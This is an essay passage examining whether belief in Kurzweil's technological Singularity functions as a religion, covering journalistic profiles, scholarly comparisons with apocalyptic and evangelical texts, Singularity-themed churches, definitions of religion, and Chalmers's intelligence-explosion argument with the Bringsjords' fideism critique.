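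*Spectrum* also polled well-known scientists and technologists. Gordon Moore, whose law had inspired many of the forecasts, said he was a sceptic. Hofstadter thought a singularity might happen one day but doubted it would come in the next couple of centuries. The psychologist Steven Pinker saw "not the slightest reason" to believe in it. The Daily Omnivore's *Rapture of the Nerds* (2012) records his argument that being able to picture a future is no evidence that it is likely, with the domed cities, jet-packs and nuclear-powered cars of his childhood as examples. This answers someone who believes in the Singularity because of novels. Kurzweil based his belief on the price of computing, and Pinker's reply to that argument was that processing power does not solve problems by magic.

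### Three profiles and a rebuke

Between 2009 and 2011, three of America's most widely read publications ran long articles on Kurzweil. David Kushner's *Rolling Stone* profile, *When Man & Machine Merge*, appeared in February 2009 and focused on Kurzweil himself. Its most memorable passage is about his father, who died in 1970. Kurzweil hoped to bring him back by having tiny robots recover DNA from his grave and an AI combine it with the memories of people who had known him. Kushner had little need to mock the plan, since it would remind readers of resurrection anyway.

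Ashlee Vance wrote about money and influence in *Merely Human? That's So Yesterday*, which filled much of the Sunday business section of the *New York Times* in June 2010. He explained much more about who believed in the Singularity than about why they did. The article opened at Singularity University, where Sergey Brin of Google was attending a session through a wheeled robot that showed his face on a screen. Vance described the courses, the investors and the hope of living for centuries, and called the Singularity a "quasi-religious" answer to the fountain of youth. The sharpest criticism was political and came from the British journalist Andrew Orlowski, who told Vance that the Singularity was "rich people building a lifeboat and getting off the ship".

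Lev Grossman explained the most in his *Time* cover story of February 2011, *2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal*, which took readers through the exponential curves and the reasoning behind the date. He admitted to an "intellectual gag reflex" at the thought of immortal cyborgs but asked readers to suppress it, because he thought the Singularity was a serious hypothesis. He included an objection from the biologist Dennis Bray, who had argued at the 2010 Summit that the parts of a living cell can take on vastly more states than the parts of a circuit. Despite the cover line, Grossman's article was the least mocking of the three.

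Horgan thought even Vance had been far too kind. In *Singularity Schtick*, a post on Scientific American's blog network, he called the *Times* article an "enormous puff piece" on the Singularity "cult", and noted that "cult" was his own word. He accused Vance of implying that the idea deserved respect because smart, successful people believed in it. Horgan wrote that he knew smart, successful Catholics and Buddhists, and their faith did not make resurrection or reincarnation any more credible. The reply is fair, but the same reasoning counts against the religious comparison, because the character of the believers does not make a claim false either.

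Kurzweil had argued from the small size of the genome, and Horgan replied that genetics and neuroscience were finding more and more complexity. He took his evidence from the *Times* itself, which had reported in the same weeks that ten years of work on the human genome had produced hardly any new medicine and that a string of new cancer drugs had failed. These reports were good evidence against Kurzweil's medical timetable but had little bearing on whether machines could become intelligent. Horgan finished by wondering whether Kurzweil still believed his own predictions or was just selling books, courses and food supplements. He gave no evidence for this suspicion, and Kurzweil's grief for his father and the many pills he took every day suggest that Kurzweil was sincere.

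### The believers protest

Kurzweil's standard answer to the comparison with religion was that he had data. When a columnist asked him about it for an Easter column in 2011, he replied by email that it was "incorrect", because religions came from pre-scientific times and rested on faith, whereas his thesis rested on a detailed analysis of the history of technology. Kelly told the same columnist that Kurzweil had no doubt and had an answer for every objection. Asked whether this was faith in the traditional sense, Kelly said "Exactly." Michael Lindvall, a Presbyterian pastor in New York, compared Kurzweil's followers to the Gnostics of the second and third centuries, who thought that people saved themselves by being smart and who looked down on ordinary Christians.

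Kurzweil was describing where his belief came from, while Kelly was describing how Kurzweil held it. Both descriptions could be true, since a person can arrive at a belief by studying charts and then stop listening to objections. But certainty is a poor test of religion, because plenty of people are just as certain about nonreligious matters, including many economists.

Kurzweil had also made it harder for himself to deny that his ideas were a religion. In *The Singularity Is Near* he wrote that being a Singularitarian was a matter of understanding, not faith. A few pages away he printed a conversation with Bill Gates, who said that he liked the scientific basis of Kurzweil's ideas but found his optimism almost religious. Kurzweil replied, "Yes, well, we need a new religion," and explained that the old ones had mainly served to make death acceptable when nobody could do anything about it.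 When Gates asked whether the new one would need a charismatic leader, Kurzweil said that this was part of the old model and something to get away from.

Other believers were angrier. *Will the "Geek Rapture" Nonsense Ever Stop?* (Singularity Utopia, 2011), a pseudonymous post on the Singularity Weblog, responded to the novelist William Gibson, who had spoken of a "geek rapture". The blogger argued that critics confused resembling a religion with being one. A cheetah and a car are both fast, but a car is not a cheetah, and heart transplants save lives without being miracles. This argument works if the only resemblance is that religion and technology both promise a better world, but the critics had also pointed to the date, the escape from death and the certainty. The post was also unlikely to reassure readers who already suspected a religion, because it said that the Singularity would make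 gods redundant and that humans would "supersede God's hypothetical supernatural powers".

In the summer of 2011, Stross published an essay against the Singularity, arguing among other things that people want machines that help them and have little use for machines with wishes of their own. A week later he wrote about Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox librarian who taught that humanity's common task was to use science to raise the dead. Stross considered Fyodorov one of the roots of Extropian thought. *Charlie Stross: Federov’s Rapture*, a calmer reply on LessWrong, called Fyodorov a well-chosen historical figure but suspected that the point was only guilt by association. It noted that Pythagoras was a vegetarian, and nobody concludes from this that geometers must give up meat.

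## How scholars of religion tested the comparison

Most critics who called the Singularity a religion had done so in a headline or a phrase, but Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies at Manhattan College in New York, compared Moravec's and Kurzweil's beliefs one by one with those of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) found three elements in the ancient texts: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and hope for purified bodies fit to live in it. He argued that popular books on robots had given all three the authority of science. In a 2010 book with the same title, he added a fourth element, dualism.

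Robert Geraci uses "Apocalyptic AI" to mean a handful of popular science books, chiefly Moravec's and Kurzweil's, not AI research in general. His ancient sources include Paul's letters, Revelation and three Jewish works outside the Hebrew Bible. Two of these, 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch, date from the decades after the Romans destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem in 70 CE. Most of the third, 1 Enoch, is older.

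### Belief by belief

Dualism divides the world into two opposed parts. In 4 Ezra an angel explains that God "has made not one world but two", a corrupt one now and a better one to come. Geraci sees the same division when Moravec and Kurzweil set mind against body, or software against hardware, and put all the value on one side. But the ancient writers contrasted a wicked age with a just one, and they generally expected people to have bodies in both. Kurzweil also denies being a dualist, writing in *The Singularity Is Near* that transcendence "need not compel us to adopt an ornate dualist view", since what lasts is a pattern in matter. Geraci's comparison still has some basis, because a pattern that can move from one body to another is much like a soul, but that idea probably owes more to Plato than to the apocalypses.

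The alienation in 4 Ezra is political. Ezra lies awake in Babylon and asks whether Babylon's deeds are better than Zion's, since Babylon flourishes while Jerusalem is in ruins. Moravec complains that people learn slowly, forget quickly and die, and he calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst thing about death. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds the same complaint about an imperfect, mortal body among more recent technological utopians. But Ezra thinks somebody has done wrong and wants God to put it right, whereas Moravec objects to a design limit that is nobody's wrongdoing. If that counts as alienation, anyone who finds death sad is alienated.

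Apocalyptic writers also believed that the end was near and that nothing could stop it. A voice tells Ezra that the present age has twelve parts and that nine and a half of them have passed, which leaves about a fifth. Kurzweil's date of 2045 seems similarly calculated, and his law of accelerating returns makes it sound just as certain. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis went further and suggested that the rise of supremely intelligent machines might be inherent in the laws of physics.

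This is one of Geraci's better matches, but it fits Kurzweil much more closely than it fits other believers in the Singularity. In 4 Ezra, God has already decided when the end will come and who will win. Vinge listed signs that would count against the Singularity, and he did not know whether people would survive it. Yudkowsky founded an institute because he thought the outcome depended on what engineers did. Even Kurzweil's date rests on prices that anyone can look up, and those prices have fallen more slowly than he predicted.

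The idea of a new world comes from Isaiah, where God creates new heavens and a new earth, and the promise appears again in 1 Enoch and Revelation. Moravec pictures robots spreading through space and leaving behind "a subtler world, with less action and even more thought". Kurzweil expects intelligence to spread through the universe until it "wakes up". Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, add that both the religious and the technological versions have two stages. In Revelation, Christ reigns for a thousand years on the old earth before the new one appears. Moravec expects machines to give people a time of ease, a "comfortable tribalism" that Geraci likens to the Garden of Eden, before machine life replaces biological life. Revelation ends with the new creation complete and God living among people, but Kurzweil's universe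 has no finished state, because he expects intelligence to keep growing and perhaps to spread into other universes.

Paul told the Corinthians that flesh and blood could not inherit the kingdom of God, and that believers would be changed "in the twinkling of an eye" into people who do not decay. In 2 Baruch the dead first rise looking exactly as they did in life, so that the living can recognize them, and the righteous become like angels only afterward. A Jewish writer had therefore already worried about how anyone would know that the right person had come back, which is also the main difficulty with uploading. Moravec offers robot bodies, and Kurzweil says that in a virtual environment "a virtual body will do just fine". But Paul's believers each receive one permanent body, whereas uploaded people could change theirs and eventually do without. Geraci notes that one of the authors he studies,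 the engineer Kevin Warwick, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies.

The last match is the resurrection of the dead. In the Book of Daniel, the dead awake, some to everlasting life and some to shame. Moravec thought that minds with enough computing power could simulate the past so precisely that the dead would live again, and Kurzweil hopes to bring back his father. The resemblance to religion is obvious, and Kurzweil does little to hide it. But the dead in Daniel rise to be judged, while Kurzweil's father would return because his son had kept his papers, regardless of how he had lived.

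The largest gap in Geraci's comparison is judgement. In the ancient texts, God ends the world to separate the just from the wicked, so readers who want to be saved have to live justly. Moravec and Kurzweil make no such demand, since immortality goes to whoever is alive when the technology arrives and can get hold of it. Geraci knows that almost all the writers he studies reject the God of Judaism and Christianity, but he thinks they keep the structure of the old hope and put evolution in God's place. He is largely right about the structure, but a salvation without sin or judgement makes no moral demands, and those demands were much of what made apocalyptic belief a religion.

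### Japan and the question of descent

Two beliefs can resemble each other because one came from the other, or because people everywhere fear death and hope for better times. Geraci (2010) argues for the first explanation in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, where he calls the belief in uploading and transcendent computers "the result of pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs". He supports this by contrasting the West with Japan.

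In Shinto, the traditional religion of Japan, a sacred power called *kami* can be present in trees, rocks and things that people make. In 1928 the biologist Makoto Nishimura built a golden automaton to celebrate the emperor's accession, and it looked so much like a Buddhist statue that some visitors prayed to it. When factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals and workers offered flowers. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. Geraci warns against overstating this claim, because in Mori's Buddhism everything has the Buddha-nature, and Mori doubted that anyone could be sure a robot would ever be conscious. Geraci argues that Japanese religion made it easy to welcome robots as companions in ordinary life, without anyone needing to leave their body.

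The contrast shows that a country can lead the world in robotics without making uploading a goal. It is much weaker evidence of where the idea of uploading came from. Japan and the United States differ in many ways besides religion, and Geraci himself says the subject needs considerably more data. Japanese artists have also imagined minds leaving their bodies for computer networks, most famously in the manga *Ghost in the Shell*, which began in 1989.

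Geraci, in *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement*, an extract from a later book, points out that apocalyptic thinking permeated medieval Europe, and that conflict with the Soviet Union later revived such anxieties in American science and popular culture. This is background, and a historian would also want to see how the idea was passed on. Geraci is more specific about Moravec, who by his account took much of his vision from Arthur C. Clarke and other science-fiction writers.

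In 2024 the scholar of religion Oliver Krüger proposed a more direct link, between Kurzweil and Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist. Teilhard taught that evolution passes from matter to life and from life to mind, and that all life will finally converge on God at what he called the Omega Point. The physicist Frank Tipler openly borrowed the Omega Point in the 1990s for his theory that computers at the end of the universe would resurrect everyone. Kurzweil divides history into six epochs: matter, life, brains, technology, the merger of humans with machines, and the waking universe. Krüger observes that the first three and the last correspond to Teilhard's stages, although Kurzweil does not name Teilhard as a source. The waking universe is harder to attribute to chance than the first three epochs, which two writers who both start from evolution might arrive at independently.

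Krüger's larger argument is about the modern belief in progress, whose origins historians have long disputed. The philosopher Karl Löwith thought it was the Christian story of salvation with God taken out, and Hans Blumenberg replied that the Enlightenment had produced it independently. Krüger points out that many eighteenth-century British and American thinkers never separated progress from salvation. Joseph Priestley, a chemist and minister, thought God intended humanity to improve the world through science and politics. If the Singularity comes from this tradition, asking whether it is secular or religious assumes a division that these thinkers did not make. Krüger adds that people who insist on the division have their own reasons for it, since secular transhumanists such as Bostrom and More don't want their movement to include religion, and conservative theologians don't want transhumanist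 ideas in their faith.

The computing scholar Syed Mustafa Ali (2019) argued that Geraci had ignored the history and politics of race and colonialism. Ali linked talk of an AI apocalypse to a "White Crisis" and asked whose world the believers think is ending, but did not dispute the parallels with Paul and Ezra. Geraci and Robinson praised the essay and included it in the symposium they introduced.

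### Kurzweil and the evangelicals

Ronald Cole-Turner, who taught theology at Pittsburgh Theological Seminary, chose a comparison closer to a Californian conference audience than ancient texts are. In *The Singularity and the Rapture* (2012), he compared Kurzweil with three American evangelical authors whose books may together have sold more than 100 million copies.

The closest match is Hal Lindsey, who wrote *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970) with Carole Carlson. Lindsey took Jesus's saying that "this generation" would live to see the end and applied it to the generation that saw the founding of Israel in 1948. He counted a generation as about forty years. He predicted that the Rapture would come almost without warning, followed by seven years of tribulation, the thousand-year reign of Christ and a new universe. Cole-Turner finds that Lindsey and Kurzweil agree that the great changes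 will come within a generation, in distinct stages that people can know in advance. Kurzweil even has something like a Rapture, since he discusses the suggestion that advanced civilizations might fill their region of space with intelligence and then leave for a universe they have made. Both men also promise better bodies. Lindsey tells readers with a weight problem that they will be able to eat in heaven, and Kurzweil expected a drug to make this possible within ten years.

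Lindsey and Kurzweil disagree about technology and about what people can do. For Lindsey, technology only makes matters worse, chiefly through nuclear war, and people play almost no part in events apart from choosing whether to accept Jesus. For Kurzweil, people bring about the Singularity by building things. Cole-Turner adds that the difference in human control is smaller than it looks, because humans lose control in Kurzweil's story too once superhuman minds exist. He places Vinge nearer to Lindsey, since both expect powers that may be hostile. Kurzweil is more like the other two evangelicals, Rick Warren and Rob Bell, in his confidence that all will be well. But Warren warned his readers that they would never become gods, and called the idea "Satan's oldest temptation".

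The shared stages prove little, because economists and engineers also forecast in stages. The claim that everything will happen within a generation is more revealing. Cole-Turner compares it with the belief of the first Christians, who expected the dead to rise within a few decades. When this did not happen, they revised nearly every article of their faith but kept the faith itself. Lindsey's forty years ran out in 1988, and Cole-Turner sees Warren's refusal to discuss dates as another such adjustment. He leaves open whether believers in the Singularity will adjust in the same way. Moravec has already moved his date for human-level machines, while Kurzweil has kept both of his. Moving a date is ambiguous evidence because good forecasters also revise, but unlike Lindsey's readers, they would become less confident in the whole idea when a date failed.

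The sociologist James Hughes, a former director of the World Transhumanist Association, wrote about the same subject as an insider. He thought that millennial hopes were ancient, found in many cultures, and common among people who considered themselves secular. In his view, they had sometimes done good by pushing reluctant institutions to act, but they also led people into typical mistakes, such as believing that everything will turn out well, that disaster is certain, that nobody can change the outcome, or that a chosen few must save the world. Hughes therefore treated the comparison as a list of errors to check for. This seems more useful than a verdict on whether the belief is religious, because a believer can use the list without first agreeing to be called religious.

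### Uploading and the afterlife

In a 2012 essay, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot compared uploading with doctrines of life after death rather than of the end of the world, setting Kurzweil and Moravec beside Paul, Maimonides, Anselm and Luther. Maimonides, the twelfth-century Jewish philosopher, held that God would first return the dead to their bodies for another long life, and that the world to come would follow. Moravec's uploaded people likewise live first in robot bodies and later in pure software. Anselm of Canterbury wrote in the eleventh century that the light in which God lives was too bright for him to look at. Kurzweil similarly says that the Singularity, like the sun, is hard to look at directly and better to squint at.

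Such echoes are suggestive at most, and Proudfoot's philosophical point is more serious. Believers in resurrection have to explain why the risen person is the one who died and not a replica. People who hope for uploading have the same problem, and she argues, like Schneider, that calling the person a pattern does not solve it. Making only one copy does not help, because that copy has no better claim to be the original than a second one would have. Religious believers can at least say that God will make sure the right person returns. Proudfoot also objects to the assumption that superhuman minds would be kind enough to bring anybody back, since nobody knows what such minds would want.

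She explained the appeal of both hopes with terror management theory, a school of psychology which holds that people cling to beliefs that protect them from the thought of death. She added that this does not make the Singularity hypothesis false, any more than it makes religion false. Francis Heylighen, a Belgian researcher on complex systems, accepted nearly all of the parallel in his reply, but complained that her distinctions about identity mattered only to philosophers because they made no practical difference. They would presumably matter to someone deciding whether to have their brain scanned for uploading.

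### Kurzweil on God

*Ray Kurzweil and the Postsecularization Hypothesis* (Cannon, 2014) collects passages in which Kurzweil himself uses religious language. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* he predicts that machines will claim to have spiritual experiences and will go to "real and virtual houses of worship" to meditate and pray. In *The Singularity Is Near* he writes that the Singularity "will ultimately infuse the universe with spirit". He told Bill Gates that the world needed a new religion, which should keep respect for human consciousness from the old religions and the importance of knowledge from the arts and sciences. He added that this religion had no God yet but would have one. He said the universe will become conscious once intelligence has filled its matter and energy, and he called this "about as close to God as I can imagine". In the film *Transcendent Man* he answers "not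 yet" when asked whether God exists.

Kurzweil's God does not exist yet, so it did not create the world, gives no commands and does not hear prayers. Cole-Turner describes it as a God who arrives at the end, "as much an effect as a cause". Kurzweil also says that evolution moves towards infinite knowledge and love without ever reaching them, so even the finished God would fall short of the traditional one. He often uses "spirit" to describe something ordinary. For example, he calls being conscious spiritual in itself, which would make everyone spiritual.

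Cannon, himself a religious transhumanist, thinks Kurzweil's spiritual language made him famous, because he was only a successful inventor before he used it. The timing fits, but Kurzweil also gave readers dates and charts, and nobody can tell how much the spiritual language added to his sales. It is safer to conclude that critics who called his outlook religious were not imposing a foreign vocabulary on it.

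### Groups that accept the label

A few organizations went further than Kurzweil and adopted beliefs, services or the name of a church. All are small, and most have left only rough evidence of their size.

The Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in Utah in 2006, is the most conventional. Latter-day Saints traditionally teach that people can become like God, and members of the association think that technology may be one of the means. It holds conferences and had some hundreds of members by the mid-2010s. Even this group accepts the label only in part. In *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, Cannon (2011), then its president, insisted that the association was not a religious organization and belonged to none, though it supported its members in whatever church they attended. He agreed that the Singularity was not a religion in itself, but he disliked the assumption that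 religion means blind faith, and defended a practical faith, meaning trust that people can and should work for a good result. He also said that he did not necessarily count himself a Singularitarian, so his views are weak evidence that believers in the Singularity admit to having a religion.

Terasem fits the label best. Martine Rothblatt, founder of the satellite radio company Sirius and a drug company, started it with her wife Bina in 2004. It calls itself a "transreligion", meaning that people can join without leaving their own faith. It teaches that life is purposeful, death is optional, God is technological and love is essential. Its followers hold gatherings and store "mindfiles", collections of photographs, writings and answers about themselves from which they hope future software will rebuild them. A related project built BINA48, a talking robot head modelled on Bina. Tens of thousands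 of people have reportedly opened free mindfile accounts, but far fewer seem to take part in anything resembling worship. The movement was still active in the mid-2020s.

The Order of Cosmic Engineers appeared in 2008, and its founders included the sociologist Bainbridge, co-editor of the 2002 government report. According to Geraci, its stated aim was to develop ways of preserving consciousness that would make it possible to upload minds and reconstruct personalities. It seems to have faded within a few years. Some of its circle went on to the Turing Church, which Cannon described in 2011 as basically a discussion group for religiously inclined transhumanists.

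Anthony Levandowski, who worked on self-driving cars at Google and later Uber, set up the Way of the Future in 2015 to worship an AI. Wendland (2022), in *Dürfen Maschinen denken (können)?*, a talk at a German Catholic convention, explained the founding idea that technically skilled people would build their own god, pray to it, and remind it that they had made it and expected some gratitude. The church closed after about five years and gave its remaining money, about $175,000, to a civil rights fund. Levandowski said in late 2023 that he was reviving it and that a couple of thousand people wanted to join, but neither version is known to have held regular services.

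These groups show that people can make a religion out of the Singularity, but few have wanted to, compared with the number who have read Kurzweil's books. If the hypothesis already worked as a religion for most of those who believe it, such churches should have attracted more members.

### Three kinds of definition

Scholars have never agreed on what a religion is, so whether the Singularity counts as one depends on the definition. Geraci and Robinson compare it with an undoubted religion, the Panacea Society. In 1919 a group of mostly wealthy single women in the English town of Bedford came to believe that Mabel Barltrop, a clergyman's widow, was the daughter of God. The society believed that the Garden of Eden had been in Bedford, and it sent free squares of linen, said to carry Barltrop's healing breath, to thousands of people by post. The last member died in 2012, still waiting for Jesus.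 The society's money then helped to set up a research centre on apocalyptic movements, which held a conference on AI in 2018 on the site that members had believed was Eden.

The Victorian anthropologist Edward Tylor gave a belief-based definition of religion as belief in spiritual beings. The Panacea Society fits this definition, but the Singularity does not, because a superintelligence would be a machine and Kurzweil's God would be made of matter. The Singularity comes closer to meeting a looser definition that requires only belief in superhuman beings, but its superhuman beings do not exist yet and nobody can interact with them.

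Functional definitions identify religion by what a belief does for people. Geraci relies on the historian David Chidester, who defines religion as "the negotiation of what it means to be human" in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Transhumanism clearly meets this definition. Chidester would call it an "authentic fake", something fraudulent that still gives people meaning, community and a sense of transcendence. But the definition is broad, and Chidester himself has written about Coca-Cola and baseball as religion. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim defined religion more strictly, as beliefs and practices about sacred things that unite people in one moral community. Terasem might barely meet that definition, but people who have read the same book by Kurzweil do not form a community and share no rites.

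Bainbridge developed another functional theory with the sociologist Rodney Stark. They argued that people want some rewards that nobody can give them, such as eternal life, and that religion offers promises of them instead. Bainbridge concluded that technology would banish religion by delivering the rewards themselves. But until somebody is uploaded, uploading is also a promise, so on his own theory it functions much like a religion.

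Family-resemblance definitions of religion do not require a single essential feature. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that games have no one thing in common, only overlapping similarities like those among members of a family. In the 1960s William Alston listed nine features that tend to make something a religion: gods, sacred objects, rituals, a moral code that the gods support, feelings such as awe, prayer, a picture of the world and of one's place in it, a way of life based on that picture, and a group that holds it together. Kurzweil's outlook clearly has the awe and the picture of the world. It also has a way of life, if the pills and diets count, and the beginnings of a group in the Summits, but it lacks the other five features.

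Good's argument about machines that design better machines belongs in the comparison too, since it is part of the same hypothesis.

| Definition | Good's argument | Kurzweil's outlook | Terasem | Panacea Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiritual beings (Tylor) | No | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| What it means to be human (Chidester) | Arguably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sacred things and a moral community (Durkheim) | No | No | Just about | Yes |
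| Enough of nine features (Alston) | No | Borderline | Probably | Yes |

The facts are the same in every row, so a critic who says that the Singularity is a religion and a believer who denies it may agree about everything Kurzweil wrote and disagree only about what "religion" means. The columns matter more than the rows because anyone who judges the whole hypothesis by Kurzweil's outlook will attribute to Good's argument features that it doesn't have.

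### What a resemblance can show

Defenders of the Singularity correctly reply that neither a belief's origin nor its resemblance to something else shows that it is false. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun from a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked such theories partly because they reminded him of Genesis. In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson reported the faint radiation that a hot early universe should have left behind, which was evidence for such a beginning regardless of its resemblance to Genesis.

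The origins of a belief matter when it has little else to support it. If Kurzweil expected to see his father again only because he could not bear the alternative, that would be a reason to doubt the belief. The claims about resurrecting the dead, uploading minds within a few decades and waking the universe have the closest religious parallels and the least evidence. The parallels are weak for the intelligence explosion, which also has an argument to support it. Critics have to examine that argument's premises, even if they say that people believe the claim on faith.

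Comparing the Singularity to religious prophecy can also let critics judge it by the record of earlier prophecies. In his 2018 essay *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci points out that no apocalyptic vision of the future has yet come true, so a new one deserves suspicion. He concedes that a chart of falling prices is better evidence than a dream, because people can measure technical progress. But he objects that exponential growth cannot last, and that getting from warehouse robots or automatic email replies to godlike machines is a bigger leap than the Singularity's champions admit. Automatic email replies, which Kurzweil's team at Google was working on, turned out to be a poor example, because within five years neural networks trained on text could do much more. The record also depends on whether the Singularity is classed as an apocalypse or as a forecast about computers, since apocalyptic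 predictions have all failed so far, while computer forecasts have a mixed record that includes some of Kurzweil's own successes.

Geraci's most durable claim, made in 2010, is that popular books shape what the public expects from robots and what governments fund, so people should know when those expectations have a religious shape, whether or not they come true. Congress had invited Kurzweil to speak in favour of a nanotechnology bill, and the final law included worries about superhuman machines. In a survey that Geraci promoted on robotics websites, 30 percent of hobbyists said they had read at least one of the books he calls Apocalyptic AI. The respondents were volunteers, and reading a book is not the same as believing it. When he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had spent much of his career, many people said they had never discussed Moravec's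 or Kurzweil's claims before.

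## The case for an intelligence explosion, and the charge that it rests on faith

Fideism means holding a belief on faith, without support from argument or observation. Judging whether believers in the Singularity are guilty of it requires examining the argument for an intelligence explosion, which depends on neither Kurzweil's curves nor uploading. Good stated the argument in a few sentences. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, Chalmers (2010) broke it into numbered premises so that opponents could see exactly which step they had to deny. The paper grew out of an invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York.

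### From AI to AI+ to AI++

Chalmers calls a machine AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. This timetable is much looser than Kurzweil's. Chalmers thought it more likely than not that human-level AI would exist by 2100, but he would have been surprised to see it within thirty years.

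Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a loss of interest. Chalmers did not count every possible obstacle to a singularity as a defeater, because that would have made his conclusion nearly trivial. If clever machines turn out to be unable to design cleverer ones, for example, the argument fails.

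The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument and complained in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's published article defines all three, though the definitions assume that intelligence can be compared across very different minds.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it, and an emulation that behaved like a human would count as AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. Searle objects that a computer might behave intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, since a machine that merely acted superintelligent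 would still transform the world.

The step from AI to AI+ requires an "extendible" method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction already creates human-level intelligence, but as Chalmers points out, better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation is not clearly extendible either, because a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning does seem extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train it for longer. Copying the brain, which Kurzweil thought the most compelling route to AI, is therefore not enough to start an intelligence explosion.

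The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10 percent more intelligent than the one before, the 49th generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original designers. But if the gains shrink from 10 percent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, all the generations together add only about 21 percent. Every machine designs a better one in both cases, which is all that Good's argument establishes, but only the first case leads to an explosion.

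Chalmers knew that the proportionality thesis was the weakest point of his argument, though he needed it to hold for only a hundred or so generations. His main evidence was that small differences in design ability among humans seem to make large differences to what they design. His example was Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing of importance. In his reply to 26 commentaries on the article, he expressed mild disappointment that none had concentrated on the thesis.

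Chalmers also explained how the argument could work even if intelligence is not a single thing. It needs some ability that grows when its possessors use it to build successors, and other abilities that grow along with it. Programming is a plausible example of the self-improving ability. A machine that programs better than people can write a successor that programs better still, and the successor may also be better at reasoning about other subjects. But wisdom or happiness may not improve at all, and an explosion in programming could change little else.

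He thought that if an explosion did not happen, the most likely reason would be that people, or the machines themselves, chose not to bring it about. But when he discussed this with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that their government would not try to stop it, because a foreign power would then do it first.

### Three grounds for belief

The charge of fideism came from Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. In 2011 he and Alexander Bringsjord published an abstract of the argument, *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, and a full version followed in 2012 with Paul Bello as a third author. The Bringsjords start from the New Testament's definition of faith as being certain of what we do not see, and ask what could justify belief in something both hugely important and unseen. The 2012 version adds that the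 event must be distant in time. Their main examples are the miracles of Christianity, and they argue that the Singularity belongs to the same class.

Bringsjord and Bringsjord recognize three positions on such beliefs. A rationalist believes only what a deductive argument supports, and the strictest rationalists require a proof. An empiricist believes only what they have perceived directly. A fideist thinks people should believe without evidence, or even against it. Each position has milder versions. A moderate rationalist, for example, will accept an argument that is "evident" without being proved.

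They found neither rationalist nor empiricist support for the Singularity. They answered the rationalist case by arguing that Chalmers's first premise is uncertain, since human minds might be a kind of computer that can complete infinitely many steps, which no ordinary machine could match. The observable evidence, they said, counted against the Singularity, because "a sharp toddler of today" used language far better than any computer. They concluded that belief in the Singularity was "a religious view of the lowest order", because thinkers such as Descartes and Leibniz had at least tried to give reasons for their religion.

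The classification is too strict if it demands proof or perception, because nobody can perceive a future event or prove that it will happen. An astronomer who expects a large asteroid to hit the Earth sometime in the next hundred million years would count as a fideist, despite having good evidence from old craters. The milder versions avoid this result, but critics then have to judge how strong the argument is. They can't do that just by showing that a premise is uncertain, which Chalmers had already said.

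In his reply, which appeared with the 2012 version, Vinge wrote that pure rationalism was not much use outside mathematics, and that science does best by combining reasoning with experiments designed to disprove things quickly. Technology forecasters can rarely run such experiments, so he thought they should describe several possible futures and watch for signs of each. He conceded that some of the people involved might be "somewhat fideistic", and thought this was fine, because without them there would be fewer failures but also fewer innovations. This last point defends entrepreneurs, who need to act before the evidence is in, but not people who only make forecasts.

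Bringsjord and his co-authors had also complained that believers never explained how superhuman intelligence would differ from human intelligence. Vinge suggested imagining a machine that passes the Turing test and then running it much faster, which would give what he called "weak superhumanity". Bringsjord's group had proposed its own test, in which a computer would write a program from a mathematical description of a simple function. Vinge thought that software available in 2012 might already be able to pass it.

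By 2026 this test was far too easy for AI systems, and so was the toddler's. The point about the toddler was fair in 2011, but anyone who counted it as evidence against the Singularity should now count the systems' success as evidence for it. That success supports only the first of Chalmers's premises, however, because a machine that talks as well as a person may still be unable to set off an intelligence explosion.

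### When returns exceed one

Economists have since replaced the proportionality thesis with something that can in principle be measured. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses a standard model of research, which in its simplest form is dA/dt = A^φ × R^λ. A is the quality of the algorithms, R is the amount of research effort, and dA/dt is the speed at which the algorithms improve. If λ is 1, doubling the research effort doubles that speed. If λ is lower, it less than doubles it, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If φ is 1, a team of fixed size improves the algorithms by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last.

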